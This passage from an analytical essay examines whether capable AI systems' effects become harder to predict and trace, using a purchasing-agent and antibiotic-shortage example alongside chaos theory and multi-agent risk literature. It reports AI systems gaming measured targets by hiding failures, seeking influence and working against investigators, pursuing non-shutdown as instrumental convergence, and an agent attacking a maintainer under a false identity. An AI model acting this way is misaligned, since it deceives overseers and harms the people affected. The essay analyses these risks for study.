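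Surprises also mean opposite things in the two cases. When Stockfish makes a move that looks terrible, the player should suspect that it is better than she thought, but when the random machine makes the same move, it is probably as terrible as it looks. A manager whose purchasing agent does something baffling has to decide which kind of opponent it resembles. She can't tell from the surprise alone, because an inspired cancellation and a malfunction may look identical at first.

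### Three assumptions behind the reply

An observer can predict the result from a system's greater capability only if the observer knows the system's goal, the system pursues that goal consistently, and it has enough control over its domain to succeed. All three conditions hold so obviously for Stockfish that they are easy to overlook.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that a smart system will reach whatever goal it is steering towards. An observer who doesn't know the goal can't use this claim to predict the result. She also can't test the claim by inferring the goal from the result, because any result would then count as confirmation.

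An unknown goal also makes the view pessimistic. Suppose the wholesaler's manager wants low prices and a steady supply for clinics, but the purchasing agent has come to pursue only low prices. A mediocre agent might switch a few suppliers and leave the clinics' supply much as it was. A more capable agent will find more ways to save money, and some of them will use up things the manager valued but the goal left out, such as the spare stock that protected small clinics from a bad month. The agent doesn't need to be hostile to clinics to do this, because its goal gives it no reason to turn down a saving that hurts them. As the agent becomes more capable, it becomes more certain to achieve low prices and more likely to harm something outside its goal in the process.

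The manager could at least guess what her agent's goal left out. Someone who knows nothing about a system's goal can't tell which of the things people care about are at risk, only that a very capable system would probably sacrifice many of them. In his comment, Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He found such a mind plausible, except that it is hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build it. He expected a superintelligence to inherit its builders' values unless the builders made a serious mistake. Anyone who thinks such mistakes are likely can accept his whole argument about tracks and still find it alarming. Vinge noted in his reply that his version of the singularity does not preclude "side-effects such as the destruction of humanity".

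An observer who does not know a capable system's goal may still be able to predict some of the means it will use. Money, energy and computing power are useful for almost any purpose, and so is not being switched off, so the system might seek them whatever its goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. These predictions offer little reassurance, because people also need money and energy and could end up competing with the system for them.

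The clinic's purchasing agent aimed to buy well, and a confident forecast that it would do so might have been right. But the empty shelf was a side effect, and the idea of Vingean uncertainty doesn't help people foresee results that no agent is trying to bring about.

The second assumption, consistency, fails if a system pursues low prices on Monday and fast delivery on Tuesday. It might be very good at both and still end the month with neither, because each day's work undoes the previous day's. Stockfish never has this problem, so the chess analogy can't settle whether AI models become more consistent as they become more capable. That is an empirical question.

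The third assumption is that the AI has control over its environment. Only the two players' moves change a chessboard, but a purchasing agent also has to deal with flu seasons, late lorries and doctors who change their minds. How far greater intelligence can make up for this lack of control depends partly on physics.

### Pinball and the limits of prediction

In some systems, tiny errors grow so quickly that nobody can predict far ahead, however clever they are. Such systems are chaotic. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a simple example. Three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm, stand at the corners of a triangle, with gaps *L* of 5 cm between them. A ball bounces among the disks at constant speed and without friction, and the player wants to keep it there for as long as possible. Errors grow like this:

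1. Imagine two balls heading for the same disk in the same direction, on paths a tiny distance *d* apart.
2. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at points where the surface faces slightly different ways. The angle between the two surfaces is at least *d/R*.
3. A ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrived, so the angle between the two paths after the bounce is twice as large, at least 2*d/R*.
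4. The next disk is at least *L* away. By the time the balls get there, they are at least 2*Ld/R* apart, which with these measurements is 5*d*.
5. The same thing happens at every collision, so after *N* collisions the gap is at least 5<sup>*N*</sup> times as large as it was at the start.

Suppose someone knows the ball's starting position to within one billionth of the disk's radius. Since 5<sup>13</sup> is about 1.2 billion, the error grows to about the disk's radius after 13 collisions, and no one can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Predicting each further collision requires measuring the starting position five times more precisely, so a measurement a thousand times more precise would add only about 4 collisions to the forecast.

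The ball obeys simple rules, and a student could draw its path with a ruler and compass if she knew exactly where it started. A faster computer wouldn't help much, because the missing information is about the starting point. A billionth of 2 cm is less than the width of an atom. Heninger assumes an initial error the width of an atom and finds that it grows larger than the disk's radius after 12 collisions. He argues that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. A superintelligence with better cameras might predict the ball's path after the eighth bounce better than people can, but it would soon reach the same limit.

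AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares pinball with tic-tac-toe, which most people already play perfectly, and with chess, where there is plenty of room to surpass human skill. In pinball, there is little room for better planning once the ball is among the disks, because the task is too hard for everyone. The page puts weather forecasts more than about ten days ahead in the same class as pinball, and describes markets as probably chaotic to some extent. Markets are also hard to predict because traders look for patterns and act on them, which may make the patterns disappear.

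AI Impacts also argues that parts of the human brain are chaotic, with small differences in neural activity growing in less than a second. If so, even a very accurate copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original, which would make it harder for an AI system to manipulate people by rehearsing on simulations of them. But this part of the argument is much less secure than the pinball calculation. AI Impacts acknowledges that much human behaviour is predictable, perhaps because the relevant parts of the brain are not behaving chaotically or because the chaos averages out. For example, we can predict that a pharmacist will order more antibiotics when the shelf is nearly empty without simulating her neurons.

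### Steering without predicting

The main reply to the argument from chaos is that an agent can often control what it cannot predict. Suppose the pinball player wants to keep the ball within a millimetre of a planned path for a hundred collisions. If she can't touch it after launch, she would need to know its starting position to within a millimetre divided by 5<sup>100</sup>, which is impossible. But if she can measure the ball and nudge it back after every collision, she only needs to be accurate to within about a fifth of a millimetre each time. The error grows to a millimetre by the next collision, when she corrects it again. The accuracy she needs no longer depends on how many collisions there are.

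Heninger's own observations about pinball fit this reply. He notes that professional players catch the ball with the flippers, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, and avoid the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. He thinks this shows how chaos limits skill, because players have to keep to the predictable parts of the board. His critics can point out that professionals still score far more than beginners. AI Impacts likewise says that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but only if they make daily adjustments as new errors grow.

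The critics are right that a limit on forecasting does not limit what an agent can achieve to the same degree. A purchasing agent cannot know how many people will have flu on a given day in March, but it can keep a shelf full by checking the stock each week and ordering more. Heninger is right that intelligence alone is not enough, because steering by feedback also requires up-to-date measurements and some way of acting on them before the errors have grown too large. If the agent loses either, the forecasting limit from the 13 collisions applies again. Other agents may also be correcting towards different results, and they can cancel out a small nudge before its effect grows.

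AI Impacts describes a story that people sometimes tell, in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that no human could understand, ending with factories capable of killing everyone. AI Impacts calls such arguments ridiculous, because something in the chain would be chaotic and no intelligence could predict what followed. If that is right, a capable AI could not rely on long chains of events that it sets off and then leaves alone. It would have to keep intervening, and each intervention could leave evidence for an investigator.

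Chaos therefore makes some effects unpredictable to the AI as well as to the people watching, whatever the difference in intelligence between them. The pinball is just as unpredictable when a child launches it. This doesn't support the idea that effects become less predictable *as AI becomes more capable*, but it does limit Yudkowsky and Soares's claim to results that the system can keep steering towards.

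It also matters much less for some questions asked after the event. If a camera has filmed the ball, anyone can explain each bounce, although nobody could have forecast the path. As with the clinic's shortage, it is harder to say what would have happened otherwise. Nobody may ever know whether the ball would have ended up in the same place if a passing lorry had not shaken the table.

### How well people have predicted social outcomes

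Nobody can derive a limit for supply chains or family life as Heninger did for pinball, but researchers have measured how well people predict social outcomes in practice. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known attempt, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. The challenge used data on 4,242 families with a child born in a large American city around 2000, including 12,942 variables for each family from the child's birth to age nine. Its organizers asked researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, eviction and material hardship. The 160 teams that made valid submissions could see the outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for others.

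The organisers scored each set of predictions by comparing its squared errors with those of someone who gives every family the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors of the average)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and one that is no better than predicting the average outcome scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the winners. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

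Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They divide the error into two parts. *Learning error* is the gap between a model's prediction and the true average for people with the same recorded data, and better methods or more cases can reduce it. *Irreducible error* comes from differences in outcome among people with the same recorded data, and no method can reduce it without changing the task. One boy, given the pseudonym Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. Data from before he was nine could not have included this.

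*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) stresses that "irreducible" only makes sense relative to a particular set of information, and that outcomes that are hard to predict now may be trivial to predict later. For example, someone with a record of where Charles did his schoolwork that term would have made a much better guess.

The challenge predates today's AI systems, so it is a historical baseline and doesn't measure what they can do. Later work has so far found only modest improvements. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same study of families to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Some outcomes were far more predictable,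 such as height (0.62) and household income (0.53), but the median gain over a single-variable model was only 0.01. The study used standard methods and leaves open how well newer ones would do, such as models pretrained on many other tables of data.

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict which Dutch adults aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams used a survey of 1,382 people, and others used government records covering about 6 million. The score was F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. On the government records, two newer methods, a fine-tuned large language model and a transformer trained on people's life histories, each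 scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of a more traditional model built from decision trees. The best survey model scored 0.76.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error was due to chance. They simulated a population in which luck affected conception, pregnancy and contraception, and found that even the best possible forecast would score only about 0.86 to 0.96, depending on the data and on how many births result from failed contraception. Real models scored well below that, so the kinds of luck they simulated explain only part of the error. The rest came from other sources, such as missing information, imperfect methods or kinds of luck that the simulation left out.

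In this study's survey, a simple model using age, gender, education, partnership and existing children scored 0.25, while a model using only people's stated intentions about whether and when to have children scored 0.64. This is relevant to Vingean uncertainty because people's intentions predicted the outcome much better than their circumstances did, as the reply about Stockfish would lead one to expect. But the predictions were still far from certain, because people change their minds and have limited control over whether they conceive.

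These studies test forecasts by observers who don't influence the outcomes, so they don't measure how well a capable AI could steer them. Charles's mother couldn't have foreseen his bad term either, but when she found out what was happening, she banned him from the basement and his grades recovered. Results that an AI system keeps checking and correcting may become as dependable as his later grades. But its side effects on people whom neither it nor anyone else is watching, such as the patients of a small clinic, are more like his grades before she found out.

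## The argument that networks of AI systems outrun human tracing

People lose track of side effects most easily when many AI systems produce them together, each reacting to the others. Several writers expect this to become normal as AI systems take over more of the work of firms and governments.

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to win someone's vote, because it soon finds out whether it succeeded, but nobody can learn this way how to help that person decide whether the candidate deserves the vote. AI makes trial and error much more powerful, so he expects institutions to get better at hitting measurable targets while drifting away from the purposes behind them. At first, people notice the drift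 and improve the targets. But as the system grows more complex, this becomes too hard for human reasoning, and the corrections are also left to trial and error, which again optimizes for something measurable. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Some of the opacity in this story comes from the targets the systems are given. Christiano imagines law enforcement that reduces complaints by suppressing them and hiding information about its own failures. If the drug wholesaler scores its purchasing agent on how many clinics report a shortage, the agent might keep the shelves full, or it might learn that clinics rarely file a report when offered an inferior substitute, and offer them one. In the second case, no shortage appears in the records, so nobody looks for its cause. Keeping longer records would not help, because the agent has influenced what people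 write in them.

Christiano also worries that training could produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such systems would do well in training because doing well is a good way to gain influence. He doesn't know how often this would happen but finds it very plausible that it would happen by default. People can weed these systems out only while they understand more than the systems do. After that, they need AI systems to do the weeding, and those are subject to the same pressure. Greater capability then makes causes harder to find, because the system under investigation is working against the investigator.

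Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, need neither deception nor a hunger for influence. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people's interests partly because they depended on people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that this tie will weaken as AI systems replace people. The drift can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its instructions specify. They expect people to understand less and less in all three areas:

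- In the economy, markets might move too fast and become too complex for people to make informed decisions or to regulate them. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they don't comprehend.
- In culture, AI systems might produce works and meanings, largely for one another, that people cannot fully understand.
- In government, citizens can question a human official, but an AI system's decisions might be too complex for any meaningful review, or the review might itself depend on more AI. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret might become impossible to follow without AI help.

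Kulveit and colleagues present these as possibilities and support them with reasoning about incentives, not with measurements of how much people understand. Their main argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on its causes being untraceable, because people might understand an economy perfectly and still have no influence over it once it no longer needs them.

They argue that managers may not be able to keep reviewing what their agents do, because firms that insist on strict human oversight would be slower and more expensive than their rivals and might go out of business. If so, a wholesaler that reviews every large cancellation may not survive.

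Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, described a similar process in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), where "multipolar" means that there are many powerful AI systems instead of one. In his main story, companies automate their management and trade more and more with one another, until people can no longer follow or stop what the companies are doing. Critch stresses that such a process can reach the same end whichever agents carry it out. Even if an investigator with perfect records correctly found that one wholesaler's agent set off the antibiotic shortage, banning that agent would not help if another wholesaler's agent would have set off the same shortage a week later.

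In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues focus more on interactions between agents. They sort failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and argue that these can arise among agents that each seem safe when tested alone.

### How the clinic's shortage becomes hard to trace

With so few agents, an investigator could write out the chain from the cancelled order to the empty shelf on one sheet of paper. The argument is that real networks would complicate every stage.

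Delegation is one thing that can make actions hard to trace. The purchasing agent might start a second agent to compare suppliers, which starts a third to negotiate. If all three use the same login and the helpers shut down when they finish, the manufacturer's log records only that the wholesaler's account cancelled an order, not which agent decided to cancel it or on what instructions.

The agents also adapt to one another. The rival wholesalers' agents may have learned that the manufacturer serves early orders first, while the manufacturer's agent has learned to treat early orders as exaggerated. After a few months, each agent's behaviour makes sense only if you know how the others behave, though they may never have exchanged a message about it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a study of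 German petrol stations. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors, although the algorithms could not communicate. The algorithms were not built on language models, so this kind of adaptation doesn't require the capabilities of recent AI.

Adaptation can turn into a feedback loop. Suppose the cancellation removes 100 packs from the market, and for every missing pack the other agents buy 0.8 extra packs as a precaution. They first buy 80 packs. Those are then missing too, so they buy another 64, and so on, until 500 packs are missing in total. If they bought 0.9 packs for each missing one, the total would be 1,000. An investigator who finds the cancelled order has found the trigger, but the order directly removed only 100 of the 500 packs. The other 400 are missing because of how the agents responded to one another.

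Speed mostly affects whether anyone can step in. If the agents complete every round of buying in one afternoon, the manager learns of the shortage too late to stop it, but the logs are the same length as if the buying had taken a month. Speed hampers tracing only in special cases. For example, if two firms' clocks differ by two seconds and their agents react within one, the logs can't show which agent acted first.

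A more serious obstacle is that the agents belong to different firms. Each company can log its own agents, but Reid and colleagues point out that the logs stay separate unless the firms have agreed on a way to identify one another's agents and combine the records. The wholesaler and the manufacturer may both be unwilling to share their records of what was sent and received.

Finally, the people who used to check each stage are gone. A purchasing clerk who cancelled a large antibiotic order would probably have rung the manufacturer, and someone there might have asked whether the clinics would be all right. They could have stopped the shortage or, failing that, told an investigator about the call. Keeping some staff as reviewers may not make up for the loss of these checks. Reid and colleagues describe how people who approve large numbers of automated decisions come to trust them too much,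 tire of reading them and eventually lose the skills to judge them.

Reid and colleagues describe three ways an investigation of such a shortage could fail. The records may be incomplete, or they may be complete but so extensive that the decisive step is hard to spot. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. They call this last case diffuse causation and think better record-keeping would solve the other two.

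Even when causation is diffuse, people can know exactly what happened. Suppose a manufacturer can ship 1,000 packs a week, and the agents of twenty wholesalers normally order 50 each. One week all twenty agents order 55, so the orders total 1,100 and exceed the supply. If any one agent had ordered its usual 50, the total would have been 1,095 and there would still have been a shortage. No single agent's increase was decisive, but together the increases caused the shortage. That all twenty agents ordered a tenth more than usual is a full explanation, and a regulator can use it to work out what to prevent.

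Most of this is still a forecast. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and concluded that in mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents to one another by design. Firms mostly used agents internally, where a person or a program could check the output, or gave them narrow tasks with customers. Some agents are connected by design, such as coding agents that start helpers to work in parallel, and agents can also affect one another by accident. In one experiment where several agents shared a file system, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts and another created an empty file with the list's name. Agents that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for it. People worked out how the belief spread by looking at the files, which they could not have done from the agents' messages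 alone.

### Complexity and coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, or a lack of slack.

A system can have one property without the other. Perrow considered universities complex but loosely coupled, because departments affect one another in odd ways but there is usually time to fix problems. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so its operators understand what is going wrong even if they can't stop it. Nuclear power plants are both complex and tightly coupled. During the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open while an indicator suggested that it had closed, and the operators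 made the accident worse by acting on a mistaken belief about the plant's condition.

The antibiotic market becomes more complex in Perrow's sense as agents learn to respond to one another, and more tightly coupled as firms hold less stock. If every wholesaler keeps six weeks' supply, someone will notice a cancelled order and fix it, but if they keep only three days' supply, the shelves are empty by the end of the week. Greater capability may tighten the coupling, because a better purchasing agent is more likely to save money by running down spare stock. The firm could still forbid the agent to go below six weeks' supply, but it would lose the savings.

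Perrow's theory supports the claim about tracing less than it may seem to. The operators at Three Mile Island could not understand the accident while it was happening, but investigators later reconstructed it, and Perrow relied on their work to describe its interactions. Complexity and tight coupling explain why people fail to foresee or stop an accident. Whether people can explain it a year later depends on what evidence survives, and that evidence may be harder to gather from an antibiotic market with dozens of owners and control rooms than from a power plant with one of each.

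### Counting the possible chains

A simple count shows why networks look so forbidding. Suppose there are *n* agents, and any of them can hand a task on to any other. A chain with four handovers can start with any of the *n* agents, and at each handover there are *n* − 1 agents to choose from (a task may return to an agent that has already had it). The number of possible chains is therefore

n × (n − 1)<sup>4</sup>

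With 10 agents, there are 10 × 9<sup>4</sup>, or 65,610, chains. With 100 agents, there are 100 × 99<sup>4</sup>, or about 9.6 billion, which is almost 150,000 times as many.

These numbers matter much more for predicting what will happen, since any of the chains might occur, than for tracing what did happen, since only one of them occurred. If every agent logs where each task came from, an investigator can start at the clinic and look up four entries, whether there are 10 agents or 100. If the last agent's log is missing, she has 99 candidates for the one before it, which is tedious but manageable. She faces all of the roughly 96 million chains that could have ended with that agent only if nobody kept logs.

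The formula doesn't include capability, so a hundred crude agents have as many possible chains as a hundred capable ones. Those who think capability matters can reply that firms will use more agents if the agents are better, and will trust them with longer jobs, which raises the numbers that go into the formula. With ten handovers instead of four, even ten agents have about 35 billion possible chains. But capability could also lower those numbers, since a better agent might do alone what once took five agents and four handovers.

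The count also makes tracing look easier than it is. A log of handovers doesn't show what would have happened without a given action, and when actions interact, the investigator can't always test them one at a time. In the case of the twenty wholesalers, the shortage still happens if any single agent's extra order is removed. A single rerun with all twenty extra orders removed would show that together they caused the shortage, so the investigator would hardly need to test all 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, or about a million. But she has to think of trying that rerun, and she needs a good enough simulation of the market to run it in.

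### A theorem about accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer what looks like a mathematical proof that responsibility gets lost in such networks. They consider groups of people and AI agents, and ask when it is possible to divide responsibility for an outcome among the members. They require any acceptable division to satisfy four axioms:

1. *Attributability*: a member bears responsibility only if its actions had a causal effect on the outcome.
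2. *Foreseeability bound*: a member's share of responsibility can't exceed the probability it could have given the outcome, knowing what it knew when it acted.
3. *Non-vacuity*: at least one member's share is large enough to matter.
4. *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1, so that no responsibility is left over.

The theorem applies only if the group contains a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. For example, the wholesaler's agent might delay deliveries, a pharmacist might respond by ordering more, and the manufacturer's agent might then ration supplies because of her orders, causing further delays.

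Tibebu and Shemtaga also give each AI agent an autonomy score between 0 and 1. It is the product of two numbers, one for how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and one for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent with 0.9 on the first and 0.8 on the second scores 0.72. Let Λ be the lowest score of any AI agent in the loop, and let |C<sub>min</sub>| be the number of members in the smallest such loop. The proof goes roughly as follows:

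1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by the first axiom only they can bear responsibility for them.
2. To foresee such an outcome, each member would have to predict agents whose actions and beliefs are partly hidden from it. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can therefore give the outcome a probability above 1 − Λ.
3. By the second axiom, no member's share can exceed 1 − Λ, so all the shares together can't exceed |C<sub>min</sub>| × (1 − Λ).
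4. By the fourth axiom the shares must add up to 1. This is impossible if |C<sub>min</sub>| × (1 − Λ) is less than 1, which is the case whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/|C<sub>min</sub>|.

For a loop of three, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. Tibebu and Shemtaga work through invented examples of this size:

| Invented example | Lowest autonomy score | Most responsibility the loop can bear | Can the shares add up to 1? |
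|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice in a hospital | 0.175 | 3 × 0.825 = 2.475 | Yes |
| Financial trading | 0.621 | 3 × 0.379 = 1.137 | Yes, barely |
| Trading with more autonomous agents | 0.700 | 3 × 0.300 = 0.900 | No, a tenth is left over |

They then generated 3,000 random groups on a computer. Responsibility was left over in every group above its threshold and in none below it. This result was almost inevitable, because they calculated the leftover responsibility from the same formula as the threshold. They acknowledge that the tests check only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

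The second axiom is much stricter than ordinary ideas of responsibility. For example, suppose a driver alone on the road runs a red light, knowing there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a pedestrian, and hits one. The axiom limits the driver's share of responsibility to a thousandth, and nobody else is there to bear the rest. This gap arises without any AI or feedback loop, which suggests that the axiom itself causes it.

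The second step of the proof also looks doubtful. The limit that Tibebu and Shemtaga use in the theorem leaves out how often the outcome normally occurs, although a related limit they derive in an appendix includes it. The theorem may therefore fail for common outcomes. For example, if small clinics run short of antibiotics in nine winters out of ten, a pharmacist can be 90% sure of a shortage next winter, however autonomous the agents are.

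Even if the proof is sound, it has little to do with tracing. Tibebu and Shemtaga start from a complete causal model of the group, which is what an investigator is trying to obtain. Their limit on foresight concerns what members knew when they acted, so later discoveries can't change it. They therefore conclude that better audits can't solve the problem while the agents stay equally autonomous. Even if an audit revealed every step that led to the empty shelf, the shares would still not add up to 1.

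The threshold also rises with loop size, from 0.5 for a loop of two to 0.9 for a loop of ten. Larger loops can have more autonomy before responsibility goes missing because they have more members to share it. If the theorem were about how hard it is to trace causes, one would expect larger loops to be worse. The threshold applies to autonomy rather than capability, so a very capable agent whose supervisor approves all its actions has a score of 0.

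One of their intermediate results does matter for tracing. They argue that in a feedback loop, the effects of the individual members don't add up to the total effect, even for someone who knows all of them perfectly. For example, an investigator can explain how the agents' reactions to one another caused the 400 extra packs to go missing, but there may be no correct answer to how many of those packs each agent accounts for.

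Accountability can also fail when the chain of events is short. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements of people, AI systems and institutions make accountability impossible. From published research and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they identified 20 conditions that contribute to this, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its contribution. It was clear which agent had done it and what had set it off, but the agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person who ran it.

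### Whether AI systems could manage the complexity

Critics call the stories about gradual loss of control speculative and complain that they lack clear steps and leave the critical factors unidentified. AI systems might be much better than people at managing complexity and coordinating with one another. If so, a world with many of them could be better run than today's. Critics also suggest that AI systems could forecast the results of a request before anyone carries it out. The purchasing agent would then warn its manager that cancelling the order might leave small clinics without antibiotics, and the manager could decide whether the saving was worth it.

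Those who fear incomprehensible networks can answer that forecasts help only people who act on them. A firm that waits for a forecast may lose business to one that doesn't, and a few careless firms could cause a shortage. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about competition and human oversight in general. The critics reply that if a few careless people could do so much damage, everyone else would have strong reasons to take precautions.

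Forecasts could also cause the problems they predict. If the wholesalers' agents, which can't see one another's stock, all predict a shortage and buy early, they may create one. A regulator with access to every firm's data could do better, but firms would have to agree, or be forced, to share it.

Christiano would instead question whether people can trust the AI systems that do the forecasting and checking. If those systems pursue a measurable stand-in for the truth, such as the manager's satisfaction with their explanations, they may produce explanations that are satisfying but wrong. The critics partly concede this. They expect things to go well if AI systems have no serious gaps in their judgment and people can generally control them, but these conditions are much of what Christiano doubts.

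This doubt is a smaller problem for tracing than for forecasting, because people can check an explanation of a past event without fully trusting its source. Suppose a regulator's AI investigator reads several million messages and concludes that the cancelled order caused the clinic's shortage. The regulator can check this without reading all the messages herself. She can ask for the dozen log entries that support the conclusion and have a person read them, and she can give the same records to an AI system from a different company. If the firms have saved their agents, she can also rerun the market with the order left in place and see whether the clinic still runs out.

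Such checks expose false explanations better than incomplete ones. If the cancellation and the rivals' hoarding were both necessary to cause the shortage, the clinic's shelf would stay full in a rerun without the cancellation, and the regulator might conclude that she had found the cause. She would learn about the hoarding only if the AI investigator mentioned it or she thought to test it herself.

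## The argument that opacity depends on how systems are built and used

Several writers think that much of AI's opacity comes from people's decisions about how to train systems, where to use them and what to record. For example, the regulator can rerun the antibiotic market only if the firms saved their agents, and she can read the logs only if somebody decided to keep them. People made those decisions long before the clinic ran out. If these writers are right, the effects of a very capable system could be easier to trace and explain than those of a crude one.

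### Training without understanding

One version of this view blames the way developers make AI systems. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, set it out as an argument about existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning risk to humanity's survival or future:

1. So far, people have developed technology largely by understanding the mechanisms that make it work.
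2. Developers create AI systems by starting with a random system and repeatedly adjusting it towards the behaviour they want, so they don't know what mechanisms the finished system uses.
3. Systems whose mechanisms nobody understands are more likely to have undesired consequences than well-understood ones.
4. If such systems are powerful, the undesired consequences may be catastrophic.

Power matters to the argument only in the fourth step, where it determines how much damage a mistake could do. The ignorance comes from the second step, which applies equally to a weak model that developers trained in the same way. So the argument doesn't imply that a system becomes harder to understand as it becomes more capable.

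It is less clear whether developers have a choice. Nobody has written a program by hand that can do what today's language models do. If training is the only practical route to high capability, capable systems will be opaque in this sense even though capability isn't the cause. A developer could still build something less capable and better understood, but would probably lose customers.

Grace and colleagues also offer drug development as a counterexample to the first step, since it seems to involve a lot of trial and error with little understanding of mechanisms. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. People could still learn what it did to patients, and at what dose. Similarly, the wholesaler could learn from experience how often its purchasing agent cancels orders and what usually happens next.

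The counterexample shows that technology nobody understands is more common than the argument assumes. It doesn't refute the third step, since drugs do have side effects that a better understanding of their mechanisms might have revealed earlier. Drugs are also easier to learn about by trial and error than AI agents are. Aspirin is the same chemical every year, and its effects don't depend on which painkillers rival companies sell. A purchasing agent may get a new model every few months, and other firms' agents adapt to it, so last year's trial may reveal little about how this year's agent will behave.

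### Deciding where to use AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasize how AI is used more than how it is trained. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that institutions will shape its effects as they did with electricity and the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument partly on evidence that organisations often avoid models they can't understand when the stakes are high. They examined about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as estimating criminal risk or the risk that a child will be maltreated. Most used decades-old techniques with a few hand-picked variables. More complex methods were rare, and no system used transformers, the type of model behind current language systems. Narayanan and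 Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because the harder a model is to understand, the harder it is to anticipate in testing everything that could happen when people use it.

They give the example of a tool from Epic, a health records company, that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its variables was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests the tool was partly inferring the illness from the treatment. Its poor performance surprised people, but the list of variables makes the mistake easy to explain. The tool was also much worse at spotting sepsis than its tests suggested, so high capability does not explain the surprise.

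For systems that firms do deploy, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods from older branches of engineering. The wholesaler, for example, could follow the principle of "least privilege", which gives a system only the access it needs, and deny its purchasing agent permission to cancel very large orders. It could also hold every cancellation for a day so that a person can reverse it, and install a circuit breaker that stops all orders if the agent's purchases suddenly double. These measures would slow the chain of events and give people more chances to interrupt it, though they would not make the model easier to understand.

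Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on a person approving every AI action, because they expect that such reviews would usually become rubber-stamping or lose out to less safe competitors. They also predict that firms will constantly be tempted to let AI finish larger tasks from end to end, which would make its work harder to understand. They expect the resulting accidents to deter firms from going too far, with regulation as a backstop.

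This optimism depends on their view that AI systems won't be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. Those who expect strong uncontainability would reply that people writing a list of permissions can't anticipate a trick like moving a delivery of bandages to get a lower price, so they wouldn't know to forbid it.

Their evidence of caution also comes mostly from obviously sensitive uses. By contrast, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, cite the consultancy Deloitte's judgment that firms are expanding their use of agents faster than their safeguards. A wholesaler might hand purchasing to an agent with less caution than a hospital would show, because purchasing looks like a routine office task and would look dangerous only after the clinic had run out of antibiotics.

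### What an investigator needs

Hu and colleagues want firms to keep provenance records, logs that link an action to the agents, instructions and data behind it. They argue that checking each component separately isn't enough, because components that all pass inspection can still cause harm in combination. Their formula for a party's causal contribution to a harm is

κ = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, if the party's relevant decisions are removed)

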